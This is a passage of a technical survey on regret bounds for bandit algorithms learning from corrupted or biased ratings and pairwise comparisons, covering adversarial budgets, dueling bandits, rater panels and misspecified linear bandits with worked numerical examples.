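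*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) reduces the corruption term to about √(C·Σ1/Δ). For the ten arms above and C = 10,000, this is about 950. It can be below the lower bound because it applies to expected regret in the altered rewards. Regret in the true rewards includes an additional term of order C, which brings the total back above 10,000. Further improvement is limited even in the altered rewards. For linear bandits, *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that the factor multiplying √C in bounds of this type must grow at least as fast as 1/√Δ as the smallest gap shrinks.

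### Adversaries who see the choice

Widened intervals keep their guarantee even if the adversary sees which arm the learner chose. The guarantees for layered elimination, BARBAR and the algorithms without the factor K assume that the adversary chooses its changes before the learner draws an arm. A human rater sees the answer before rating it, so this assumption can be too optimistic. Wang and colleagues let the adversary see the chosen arm and its honest reward, and count only the changes to ratings that the learner receives. No algorithm can then avoid the factor K. Suppose that one arm has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, and that the adversary changes the good arm's rating to 0 the first C times the learner plays it. Until then the learner sees only zeros, so it has to try each arm about C times in turn, and on average it spends around KC/2 rounds on arms with reward 0.

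Regret guarantees are worse when the learner does not know the adversary's budget C. If the adversary makes the best arm look slightly worse than another, a learner that does well on honest ratings will soon stop playing the best arm. The adversary uses up its budget only when the learner plays that arm, so a small budget is enough. Wang and colleagues show that if an algorithm has regret R on honest ratings, an adversary with a budget of order R can force linear regret on it. If R = √T, a budget of roughly 1,000 is enough over a million rounds, and an algorithm with logarithmic regret fails at an even smaller budget. Their algorithm for unknown budgets has regret of order √(KT) + KC². For ten arms over a million rounds, this is about 4,200 at C = 10 but more than 100,000 at C = 100.

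### Options described by features

In many applications the learner can't try each option separately, because there are too many of them or they change from round to round. In a linear contextual bandit, each option has d numerical features, and its true reward is a fixed weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the weights by regression, so it can use a rating of one news article to predict the rewards of similar ones, but a false rating can also distort those predictions.

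The standard algorithm, OFUL, chooses the option with the highest upper bound, as UCB does. Its uncertainty u about an option is large if the learner has seen few options with similar features. False ratings of such options can move the regression estimate far. Earlier analyses allowed for this by adding C to the confidence radius, which gave a regret bound of order d√T + dC√T.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give uncertain observations less weight. A rating counts with weight min(1, α/u), so a distortion of size c adds at most αc to the error of the estimate, and all the distortions together add at most αC. Setting α to √d/C makes this about √d, no more than the error that noise causes anyway. The smaller weights slow down learning about unfamiliar options. Over the rounds with reduced weight, the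 uncertainties add up to about d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by a confidence radius of about √d gives an extra regret of dC. The total is of order

d√T + dC

This bound is optimal up to logarithms, even though the adversary sees the chosen option and its honest reward. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000, and the second term is equally large only when C reaches 1,000. In the older bound, a budget of C = 1 was enough to double the total.

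The learner needs C to set the weights. If C is unknown, He and colleagues suggest using √T in its place. The regret is then of order d√T as long as the true C is at most √T, but there is no useful guarantee for larger C. They also prove that any algorithm with regret R on undistorted ratings can suffer linear regret once C reaches the order of R/d. A learner can therefore tolerate more distortion only by accepting more regret when the ratings are undistorted. With ten features, raising R from 10,000 to 31,600 raises the total distortion it can tolerate from about 1,000 to about 3,200.

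Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, work out how much it matters whether the adversary sees the learner's choice. They show that this is equivalent to asking which distortions to count. Suppose the adversary plans a distortion for every option in each round. The strong measure, C, adds up the distortions of the options the learner chose. The weak measure, C∞, adds up the largest distortion of any option in each round, chosen or not. For a fixed set of options, their algorithm achieves regret of d√T + dC or d√T + √d·C∞, depending on which budget it is given, and neither rate can be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

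C is never larger than C∞, and it can be far smaller if the distortion is mostly on options that the learner rarely chooses. If the two are equal, as when raters are equally wrong about every option, the weak bound is better by a factor of √d. The learner has to randomize its choices to achieve this bound, because an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can predict each choice and distort only that option.

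Liu and colleagues also let the true rewards change from round to round. Against an adversary who sees the choice, they reached a regret bound of √(d³T) + dC and asked whether d√T + dC was possible. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) proves that it is. Algorithms for changing rewards usually divide each rating by the probability of the choice that produced it, so an adversary who waits for a choice with a probability of 1% can multiply the effect of each unit of distortion by 100. Di and Gu use estimates that limit this sensitivity. For general sets of options, though, their method must consider a number of options exponential in d, and finding an efficient algorithm with the same rate remains an open problem.

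| Result | True rewards | Budget counts | Regret, up to logarithms | With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and a budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | fixed weights | chosen option | d√T + dC | 20,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | fixed weights | largest distortion | d√T + √d·C∞ | 13,200 |
| Liu and colleagues | changing weights | chosen option | √(d³T) + dC | 41,600 |
| Di and Gu | changing weights | chosen option | d√T + dC | 20,000 |

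The learner knows the budget in all four rows. An unknown budget does less harm if the adversary has to commit to its distortion before seeing the learner's choice. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) obtains a regret bound of d√T + d^(3/2)·C in that case, even if the options in one round depend on those in the previous round. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) allows noise that occasionally takes extreme values. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) drops the assumption that rewards are linear, but its bound grows as √(TC), so C multiplies the horizon again.

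### When the budget grows with time

A budget suits distortion that is rare or that stops. If raters are instead off by 0.01 in every round, C is 10,000 over a million rounds and 100,000 over ten million, so any regret bound that contains C grows in proportion to T. The bound then allows a loss of about 0.01 per round, or 0.1 with ten arms if C is multiplied by K. A bound of 0.1 is uninformative if the gaps are also 0.1. He et al. apply their own bound to a permanent error of size e by setting C = eT, and get d√T + deT. With ten features and e = 0.01, the second term is also 0.1 per round. If C is unknown and the learner uses √T in its place, it can tolerate an average error of 1/√T, which is 0.001 over a million rounds and 0.0001 over a hundred million.

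Linear regret is unavoidable when arms are nearly tied. By the two-world argument, errors of up to e can cause any learner regret of eT, which here is 10,000. But if the arms have true means of 0.6 and 0.5, errors of 0.01 can't change their order. They reduce the observed gap to 0.08 at worst, and ordinary UCB still has logarithmic regret, with about 1.6 times as many plays of the worse arm. The budget C is 10,000 in both cases because it measures the total size of the errors and doesn't depend on the gaps between arms. A useful bound for permanent errors has to depend on how large the errors are relative to those gaps. Liu and colleagues make this comparison for errors that are small on good options and larger on bad ones.

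## Regret bounds for comparisons by imperfect raters

The budgets in the previous section add up changes to numerical ratings. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a shift acts differently. It can reverse the label after an honest judgement or change how good the options look to the rater.

### Flipped labels and shifted utilities

Work on dueling bandits usually calls the true reward μ(a) of an option its utility. Write σ(x) for the Bradley-Terry curve 1/(1 + e^−x), so that an honest rater prefers a to b with probability σ(μ(a) − μ(b)). In the flipping model, an adversary reverses some of the resulting labels, and the budget C counts the reversals. In the utility model, the rater misjudges the options, and the probability becomes

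P(a beats b) = σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + c)

where c is the shift of a minus the shift of b. The budget then adds up the size of c over all rounds.

The slope of σ never exceeds ¼, so a utility shift of c changes an arm's probability of winning by at most c/4. The +0.2 shift in the earlier example lowers the better arm's chance of winning by five percentage points, and an adversary could produce the same labels by flipping about five in every hundred. A total utility shift of 1,000 therefore does no more harm than about 250 flips, so a guarantee against flips also covers shifted utilities.

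The learner's regret in each round is the gap of the first option plus the gap of the second. It can therefore avoid regret only by comparing the best option with itself, which gives it no new information.

### Bounds for flipped labels

With a fixed set of arms, one can run two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other. Each picks an arm and records a loss if the other's arm wins. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, prove that the expected regret, measured in win probabilities, is the average of the two algorithms' regrets. UCB is unsuitable here because an arm's chance of winning depends on its opponent, and the opponent changes as the other algorithm learns. Saha and Gaillard use Tsallis-INF, which doesn't need fixed reward distributions. With K arms and C flips, their regret is of order

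C + Σ 1/Δ(a) + √K

up to logarithms, where Δ(a) is the best arm's chance of beating arm a, minus one half. An earlier algorithm by Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil had a corruption term of K²C/Δ, with Δ the smallest gap. For ten arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, each flip adds 1,000 to that bound and only about 1 to the newer one.

These two results assume that the adversary acts before it sees the learner's choice. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let it see both the chosen pair and the honest label before it decides whether to flip. As in a linear contextual bandit, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its d features. The learner protects itself as He and colleagues do for ratings, by giving less weight to labels on unfamiliar pairs. With at most C flips, the regret is of order

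(d√T + dC)/κ

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better for every link function (the curve that turns utility differences into probabilities). This is the rate for ratings divided by κ, the smallest slope of the link function over the differences that can occur. If utilities lie between −B and B, the Bradley-Terry curve has a 1/κ of about 10 for B = 1 and about 405 for B = 3. The reason is that a comparison between very unequal options almost always has the same winner, so it reveals little about the size of the difference.

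For the Bradley-Terry curve specifically, Di and colleagues also give an algorithm that removes the factor 1/κ from the √T term. The factor remains in the dC term because an adversary can concentrate its flips on lopsided pairs, where a surprise result misleads the learner most. If C is unknown, the learner can use √T in its place, with the same limits as for ratings. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) adds delayed labels. Its lower bound keeps the form d√T + dC, with a separate term for the delay.

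### Raters who improve

An adversary who flips labels at the worst moments is a pessimistic model of an ordinary rater. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts from behavioural studies in which people learn their own preferences as they use a system. In its model, a rater's utilities in round t are shifted from their true values by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. Raters improve faster when ρ is lower, with no improvement at ρ = 1. Within this limit, the shift can depend on the two options being compared and on all earlier rounds.

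Their lower bound says that some raters of this kind force any learner to have regret of at least order

d · max(√T, T^ρ)

even if the learner knows ρ. The table sets the constant to 1 and leaves out the factor d.

| ρ | Largest shift in round 10,000 | Largest shift in round 1,000,000 | max(√T, T^ρ) for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 31,600 |
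| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 251,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The √T term is the usual regret from learning with honest raters. The T^ρ term follows from the two-world argument, applied to two options whose utilities differ by e = T^(ρ−1), the largest shift that the limit allows in the final round. A constant shift of this size cancels the difference and makes every label a coin flip. The limit is higher in all earlier rounds, so the shift never exceeds it. With two choices per round, the learner's regret in one of the worlds is at least eT, which equals T^ρ.

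This also explains why a rater's improvement over time doesn't lower the regret bound. The limits for all T rounds add up to about T^ρ/ρ, and the constant shift uses a fraction ρ of that total. With ρ = 0.75, the rater can do the damage with a steady distortion that uses three quarters of the permitted total, without making the larger early mistakes that the limits allow.

Cheng and colleagues prove the bound for numerical ratings and then extend it to comparisons. They cover utilities that are linear in d features and utilities with a single smooth peak. The factor d is less well supported than the rate in T, because their proof considers one feature at a time and uses a shift that hides that feature, while a single rater would have to hide all d features at once. For linear utilities, this can require a shift d times as large. Shrinking the hidden differences to keep the shift within its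 limit removes the factor d and leaves T^ρ.

The lower bound is also a worst case in which the gap shrinks as T grows. If two options differ by a fixed 0.1 and ρ is 0.75, the shift falls below the gap after 10,000 rounds, and from then on the better option wins most comparisons. After 160,000 rounds the shift is below 0.05. A learner that knows ρ can ignore all labels up to that point, and its regret afterwards grows only logarithmically. Improvement therefore helps in the long run when there are a few clearly different options. It helps less in the setting Cheng and colleagues have in mind, where a recommender chooses from a continuous range of content, because some options always differ from the best one by less than the current shift.

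The paper's algorithm reaches the same rate in T. In each round it compares its current choice with a random nearby one, uses the label to estimate which direction raises utility, and takes a small step in that direction. The step size is proportional to 1/T^max(0.5, ρ), so the steps are smaller if raters improve slowly. In simulations with five features and 100,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the theory predicts.

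If ρ is unknown, the designer has to choose how much distortion to tolerate. A step size proportional to T^−α, with α at least ½, keeps regret sublinear as long as the total shift grows more slowly than T^((1+α)/2). However, it leads to regret of order T^α on some problems even when raters are honest. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the tolerable total shift from about T^0.75 to T^0.85, but over a million rounds it raises T^α from 1,000 to about 15,800.

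Cheng and colleagues say only that their result "hints" that improving raters are no easier to learn from than arbitrary ones. The earlier lower bounds for arbitrary corruption apply to different settings, and nobody has yet shown how much harder arbitrary corruption is when utilities are smooth and peaked.

### Adding more raters

Shi and colleagues study what a learner gains from having several raters judge each comparison. Their result covers K episodes (K is the number of episodes here, not arms). In each episode, an agent and a fixed reference policy each act for a number of steps, and M raters each say which behaviour was better. Each rater's preference probabilities may differ from an ideal rater's by a total of at most ω, the rater's budget, over all episodes. The raters' labels are independent given the two behaviours.

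If the agent knows how its actions affect its surroundings, Shi and colleagues achieve regret of order

√(K/M) + ω

times the number of features. They also prove a lower bound of order max(√(K/M), ω), so the dependence on K, M and ω is the best possible up to logarithms. The first part of the lower bound holds even for perfect raters, because M labels per episode reduce the noise in the average only by a factor of √M. The second part comes from the earlier example in which all M raters flip fair coins.

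With 10,000 episodes and 25 raters, the first term is √400 = 20, ignoring constants. Once ω passes about 20, the raters' bias adds more to the regret bound than their noise does, and adding raters helps little.

| Raters | ω = 0 | ω = 20 | ω = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 300 |
| 25 | 20 | 40 | 220 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 210 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 22 | 202 |

A budget of 20 over 10,000 episodes is very small, since it allows each rater's probabilities to be off by only 0.002 on average. If they are off by 0.01, ω is 100, and the bias term equals the noise term for a single rater. The two terms are equal when M = K/ω², which is 1/(w²K) for a constant average error w. Longer training therefore lowers the number of raters above which bias dominates. At an error of 0.002, that number is 25 for 10,000 episodes and two or three for 100,000.

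The proof treats the average of the M labels as one rater with less noise. This average rater's total deviation is still at most ω, and it equals ω if all raters deviate in the same direction by the full amount. If they deviate in different directions, their biases partly cancel, and a large panel does better than the bound. But the learner can't tell from agreement alone whether the raters share a bias. Machine judges are a particular concern because, as *JABER* (2026) points out, those that share a model family, training data or prompts tend to make similar errors. *JABER* therefore treats agreement between judges as possible evidence of shared bias as well as of a correct label.

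Correlated errors between raters can also weaken the noise reduction from averaging. If the random errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 25 raters is only about as precise as the average of four independent raters.

Adding raters also doesn't help the agent learn how its actions change the situation. If the agent has to learn this, the regret bound gains a term that grows as √K and does not depend on M, because all the raters judge the same behaviour and the agent still sees the effects of its actions only once per episode. Ignoring constants, this term is 100 for 10,000 episodes. With unbiased raters, going from one to 25 lowers the rest of the bound from 100 to 20, so the total falls from 200 to 120.

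Regret also depends on how the learner combines the labels. The obvious method is to pool them all, fit a model by least squares, and use confidence intervals that allow for noise but not for bias. Shi and colleagues argue that regret can then reach ω√K, up to a maximum of K. For 10,000 episodes and ω = 20, that is 2,000 instead of 40. As with false ratings in a linear bandit, biased labels on unfamiliar behaviour do the most damage, and because the intervals are too narrow, the learner rules out the true model. Adding raters makes this worse in one respect, because it reduces noise and so narrows the intervals further. The proof shows that pooling does not remove a bias that the raters share, but it relies on earlier work on corrupted linear bandits for the ω√K rate and doesn't construct an example.

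Their algorithm avoids the multiplication by giving less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about, much as Di and colleagues do. It needs an upper limit on ω. A limit of √(K/M) preserves the rate for unbiased raters, but this default becomes stricter as the panel grows. With K = 10,000, it falls from 100 for one rater to 20 for 25 raters. Estimating each rater's bias and subtracting it could reduce ω itself, which averaging does not.

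### Are comparisons safer than ratings?

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, prove that learning from comparisons can also take far less data, but the result depends on how they model bias in each format. Their learner has a fixed dataset of n judgements, and they measure the expected loss per decision of its final policy instead of regret during learning.

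In the rating model, a true reward r produces an average rating h(r). The function h is unknown but strictly increasing, so bias can stretch or compress the scale but never changes the order of two options. The noise is symmetric around the average, though it can have heavy tails and depend on the reward. The main example is h(r) = r², which represents a harsh rater who marks poor work down further. Comparisons, by contrast, are unbiased and follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards.

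Under these assumptions, the loss from comparisons shrinks as 1/√n. With the squared scale, the loss from ratings can shrink as slowly as 1/n^(1/4), even if the data cover every option equally. Ignoring constants, reaching a loss of 0.1 takes 100 comparisons but can take 10,000 ratings. The slow rate comes from rewards near zero, where squaring shrinks the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.03. Between 0.8 and 0.9, squaring widens the gap to 0.17, which makes the ratings more informative.

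Learning from ratings can work even worse if some options are rare in the data. A standard precaution is to subtract a penalty from the average rating of any option with few ratings. Ji and colleagues show that a penalty based only on the variance of the noise can be too small for heavy-tailed noise, so the loss never reaches zero. The guarantee for comparisons also has a weakness, because it includes a constant that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of situation-action pairs. For 100 pairs with rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 22,000.

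The obvious objection is that the proof gives ratings a bias and comparisons none. Ji and colleagues test this themselves by letting raters compare h(r) instead of r. For two options with equally many ratings and ordinary additive noise of variance σ², they find that

(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < σ²/4

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, learning from ratings takes less than a sixteenth as many samples as learning from comparisons, because a numerical rating carries more information than a binary comparison.

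They conclude that since comparisons work better in practice, people's comparisons probably contain less bias and noise. That is possible, but there are other explanations. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that when users have unknown thresholds for each grade, a fine-grained ranking takes far more ratings than comparisons, even without noise. Coarse grades alone can produce this difference. However, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper to collect, and that a comparison between two items may give little information about whether either belongs among the best.

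Neither of Ji and colleagues' models allows a bias that reverses the order of two options. They exclude such a bias because no amount of data would then identify the best option, and because they think a rater's bias should not hide the best action on average. Comparisons do not protect against this kind of bias, which could come from a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model can fit such a preference perfectly by adding it to each option's score, so the fit does not reveal the bias.

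Comparisons can mislead even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice some differences more easily than others. At one setting, A beats B about 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total wins. B's frequent wins over C put it ahead of A, although most raters prefer A to B. More comparisons of the same pairs would only make the learner more confident in this ranking.

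## Regret bounds for a distortion that never stops

If raters misjudge the options by up to e in each of T rounds, no learner can guarantee regret below eT, by the two-world argument. That argument treats each arm separately, but a learner that predicts rewards from features, as linear bandit algorithms do, can lose several times e per round. In other cases, the features make even a large distortion harmless.

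### A wrong model and wrong ratings

Most papers on "misspecified" linear bandits assume that the ratings are unbiased but the true rewards are not exactly a weighted sum of the features, and e is the largest error of the best linear fit. With biased ratings, the true rewards may be exactly linear while the ratings are off by up to e. The learner can't tell the two problems apart, because in both the mean ratings lie within e of a linear function.

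Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a programming question, and the only feature is the number of errors an answer fixes in the user's code. The true reward is 0.2 per error fixed, but raters like the friendly tone of answer B.

| Answer | Errors fixed | True reward | Mean rating | Shift | Rating per error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.17 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.30 |
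| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.30 |

UCB ignores the feature, settles on B and loses 0.2 per round. A linear learner estimates a single weight, the reward for each error fixed. Without noise, least squares gives a weight between 0.17 and 0.30 whichever answers the learner has tried. Any positive weight ranks A first, so the linear learner chooses A, the best answer, even though B gets higher ratings.

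If the ratings are right and the linear model is wrong, B is the best answer instead. UCB finds it, and the linear learner loses 0.1 per round.

Switching between the two interpretations changes the loss in any round by at most 2e, since the rewards of the best arm and the chosen arm each change by at most e. A regret bound of order eT or more under one interpretation therefore also holds under the other, up to a constant factor. A smaller bound carries over only under extra conditions, for example if every gap exceeds 2e, so that the same arm is best under both. UCB's bound of √(KT) for honest ratings does not carry over, as the example shows.

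Some papers, including *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025), define misspecification as a bias in the feedback. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu and colleagues treat nearly linear rewards as linear rewards plus corruption.

### One arm that breaks the pattern

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) prove in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that if an algorithm has regret of order d√T on every problem with exactly linear rewards, it has regret linear in T on some problem where a single arm departs from the linear pattern.

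The proof starts from an exactly linear problem with about √T arms, nearly all of them clearly worse than the best. For a fixed number of features, the algorithm can play bad arms only about √T times in total without incurring too much regret, so at least one of them gets only a few plays. The proof then raises that arm's reward until the arm is the best. The algorithm can detect the change only by playing the arm, which it rarely does, so there is a substantial chance that it keeps playing other arms and loses a constant amount in almost every round.

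This theorem concerns wrong models. If raters had merely overrated the neglected arm, the algorithm would be right to ignore it.

Ghosh and colleagues propose an algorithm that first tests for linearity by sampling d + 1 arms and checking whether the ratings of d of them predict the rating of the other. It then runs OFUL if the ratings look linear and UCB if they don't. This works for unbiased ratings that deviate from linearity on most arms, though the test will usually miss a deviation on a single arm. Falling back on UCB can do harm when the ratings are biased. In the chatbot example, the ratings fail the test, and UCB then settles on B.

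### Errors that grow with the number of features

A linear learner predicts an arm's reward by combining the ratings of other arms, and the errors in those ratings can add up. Suppose each of d simple arms has a value of 1 for a different feature and 0 for the rest, and a mixed arm has a value of 1/√d for every feature. To predict the mixed arm's reward, the learner adds up the ratings of the simple arms and divides by √d. If raters overrate every simple arm by e, the prediction is too high by de/√d = e√d, which is 10e for 100 features. If the errors had random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave an error of about e.

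Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that a learner can keep the error at about this level for any set of features. It has to choose carefully which arms to try and how often, so that no prediction relies too heavily on the ratings. About 4d·log log d + 16 arms are enough to predict every reward to within e(1 + √(2d)), apart from noise. An elimination algorithm that uses such a design in each phase has regret of order

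√(dT·log(KT)) + e√d·T·log T

Treating the shift as corruption with a budget of eT gave a second term of deT in the regret bound. With d = 100 features and e = 0.001, that term is 0.1 per round, compared with 0.01 here, ignoring the logarithm.

No algorithm can remove the factor √d in general, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. One can choose K vectors of length 1 in d dimensions so that the product of any two is at most √(8 log(K)/(d − 1)) in size. Let these be the features of K arms, and pick one arm in secret. Let the weights point in the direction of the secret arm, scaled so that its reward is

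e · √((d − 1) / (8 log K))

Every other arm then has a linear reward between −e and e, so an error of at most e can make all of these rewards exactly 0. The learner sees only zeros until it tries the secret arm, and the features don't indicate which arm that is.

With a million arms, 1,000 features and e = 0.05, the secret arm's reward is 0.15. After 100,000 rounds the learner has tried at most a tenth of the arms, so it has lost about 0.14 per round on average. If the error is in the ratings and the true rewards are linear, the learner loses at least 0.1 in every round before it finds the secret arm. With ten features, however, the formula gives a reward of only 0.014, which is less than e, so the construction does not improve on the two-world bound.

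A learner can avoid the amplification by trying nearly every arm, but this may be impossible in practice. With 1,000 features, trying about 7,700 well-chosen arms is enough to find one within 91e of the best, but finding one within 2e can require trying more than ten trillion. If the ratings are biased, the two-world bound of eT holds even with unlimited trials.

Additional structure in the rewards can also tighten the regret bound. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies rewards that are close to a smooth function over a continuous range of options. Earlier bounds multiplied eT by a factor that grows with the complexity of the functions the learner can fit. Maran and Szepesvári divide the range into small regions and fit a separate model in each, so errors in one region cannot distort predictions in another. Under fairly mild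 conditions, this reduces the term to eT, up to logarithmic factors. A bound of this size also applies to biased ratings.

### When the learner does not know e

The elimination algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues doesn't require e as an input, and supplying it would only remove the factor log T from the second term. But elimination requires a fixed set of options, and when the options change from round to round, a small shift can increase regret much more.

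Lattimore and colleagues show this for OFUL, also known as LinUCB, with two features whose true weights are 0.5 and −0.5. In the first half of the rounds, the learner's only option has features (e, 0) in odd rounds and (0, e) in even rounds, so the true rewards are e/2 and −e/2. The distortion shifts the first reward by −e and the second by +e, which reverses their signs, so the learner estimates the weights as −0.5 and 0.5. In the second half, it chooses between (2, 1) and (0, 0). The option (2, 1) has a true reward of 0.5, but the learner predicts −0.5 and picks (0, 0), which reveals nothing about the weights. With e = 0.01 and a hundred million rounds without noise, its regret is 25 million, while e√d·T is 1.4 million.

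To fix this, the learner can add a second bonus to each option's upper bound, equal to e times the total influence of past ratings on the prediction for that option. In the example, this bonus is about 3 for (2, 1), so the learner tries it. The regret is then of order d√T + e√d·T, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the learner needs to know e to calculate the bonus.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) was the first to achieve this rate with unknown e and infinitely many options. A common approach is to add a layer that runs several copies of an algorithm with different guesses of e and gradually favours the copy that earns the most reward. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) uses such a layer for rewards that change over time, treating the change within a block of rounds as misspecification.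 It is still unknown whether a single algorithm could adapt without the extra layer for general sets of options. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds that knowing the misspecification in advance also matters when the goal is to find every option close to the best.

The problem is easier if the bias shrinks. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, the bias comes from correlations between rounds, and the learner can make it vanish as T grows by delaying its updates. If the learner doesn't know the exact size of the bias, it can allow for a somewhat larger one that also vanishes. It can't do this when the raters' bias is permanent.

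An algorithm can adapt to an unknown e without discovering how biased the raters are. If raters add 0.1 for every 100 words and length is one of the features, the ratings are still exactly linear, so a test for linearity would suggest that e is zero. The good fit hides the bias, as it does when a Bradley-Terry model absorbs a preference for familiar formats.

### Gaps that are large enough

Gaps above 2e are enough to keep the best arm first when the arms are separate. With features, prediction errors can be about √d times larger, so the gaps may have to be larger too. Let Δ be the smallest gap in any round. In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) prove that if e is below about Δ/√d, their algorithm has a total regret of order d²/Δ with high probability, however long it runs. They also prove that if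 e is above that level, up to logarithms, there are problems that no algorithm can learn efficiently.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm fits its weights only to ratings of options it was still uncertain about, and discards a rating when its uncertainty about the option is below about Δ/√d. OFUL uses all the ratings, so its confidence radius has to allow for an effect of the shifts that grows as e√T. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm keeps only about d²/Δ² ratings, which limits this effect to about ed/Δ. Multiplying ed/Δ by the uncertainty threshold Δ/√d gives a prediction error of about e√d. If this error is well below the gap Δ, the learner has chosen the best option in every round whose rating it discards.

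Setting this threshold requires knowing Δ. Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves the same rate without being given Δ, by sorting the ratings into several levels of uncertainty. Both results also apply to biased ratings if each round has a single best option, because a shift this small doesn't change which option is best.

Because of its constants, the theorem for the first algorithm requires e to be far below Δ/√d. For 100 features and a gap of 0.1, Δ/√d is 0.01, but e must be below roughly 0.00001. In a problem with the same gap and a fixed set of arms without features, UCB could tolerate any e below 0.05.

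### Errors that shrink for good options

A shift may also be harmless if it is small on good options and large only on bad ones. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, assume that the error on each arm is at most a fraction ρ of its gap:

|error on arm a| ≤ ρ · Δ(a), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1

With ρ = 0.5, the error can be 0.05 on an arm that is 0.1 below the best, and 0.4 on an arm that is 0.8 below. Such an error closes at most a fraction ρ of any gap, so it can't change which arm is best when ρ is below 1. A learner that rates each arm separately can therefore tolerate any ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.5, UCB plays each bad arm at most about four times as often as it would without the error. The condition requires zero error on the best arm, but a weaker version allows a shift common to all arms.

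With features, the errors on bad arms can distort predictions for good ones. Liu and colleagues explain why regret can nevertheless stay sublinear. When the learner plays arm a, the error is at most ρΔ(a), so the total error over all rounds is at most ρR, where R is the regret. Substituting this for the corruption budget C in the bound d√T + dC gives, without constants,

R ≤ d√T + dρR

If dρ = ½, then R ≤ 2d√T. The error stays limited because a learner that plays few bad arms receives few bad ratings. Liu, Yin and Wang had already used a similar argument to show that LinUCB works without modification if ρ is below about 1/(d√log T). They point out that 1/√log T is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds. With ten features and every size constant set to 1, the other factors in their condition reduce the tolerable ρ to about 0.0025.

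They conjectured that a better algorithm could handle any ρ below 1. Liu and colleagues disproved this and showed that the threshold is about 1/√d. The reason is that in the secret-arm example, every other arm has an error of at most e and a gap about √d times as large, up to logarithms, and the learner still has to search blindly. Below the threshold, their specialised algorithm has regret of order d√T. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also reaches 1/√d, with an elimination algorithm, and shows that regret grows only logarithmically with T if there is a fixed gap between the best arm and the rest.

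These bounds carry over to biased ratings, because every gap in the ratings is within a constant factor of the true gap. But real raters may not meet this condition, which requires their errors on two nearly equally good answers to be almost the same. Raters who add 0.1 for a friendly tone violate it whenever a friendly answer is within 0.1 of a plainer best answer.

### Greedy choice despite large errors

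In the chatbot example, the linear learner chose the best answer even though the shifts were as large as the gap. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) identifies when a learner will still choose the best option despite such errors. In one of its examples, two arms have honest rewards of 20 and 18. Each arm has a single feature, equal to 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The best linear fit is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap between the rewards. Fitting the first arm alone gives a weight of 6.7, and fitting the second alone gives 18. Every least-squares estimate lies between these two values, so the weight is always positive and the learner always prefers the first arm, which has the larger feature.

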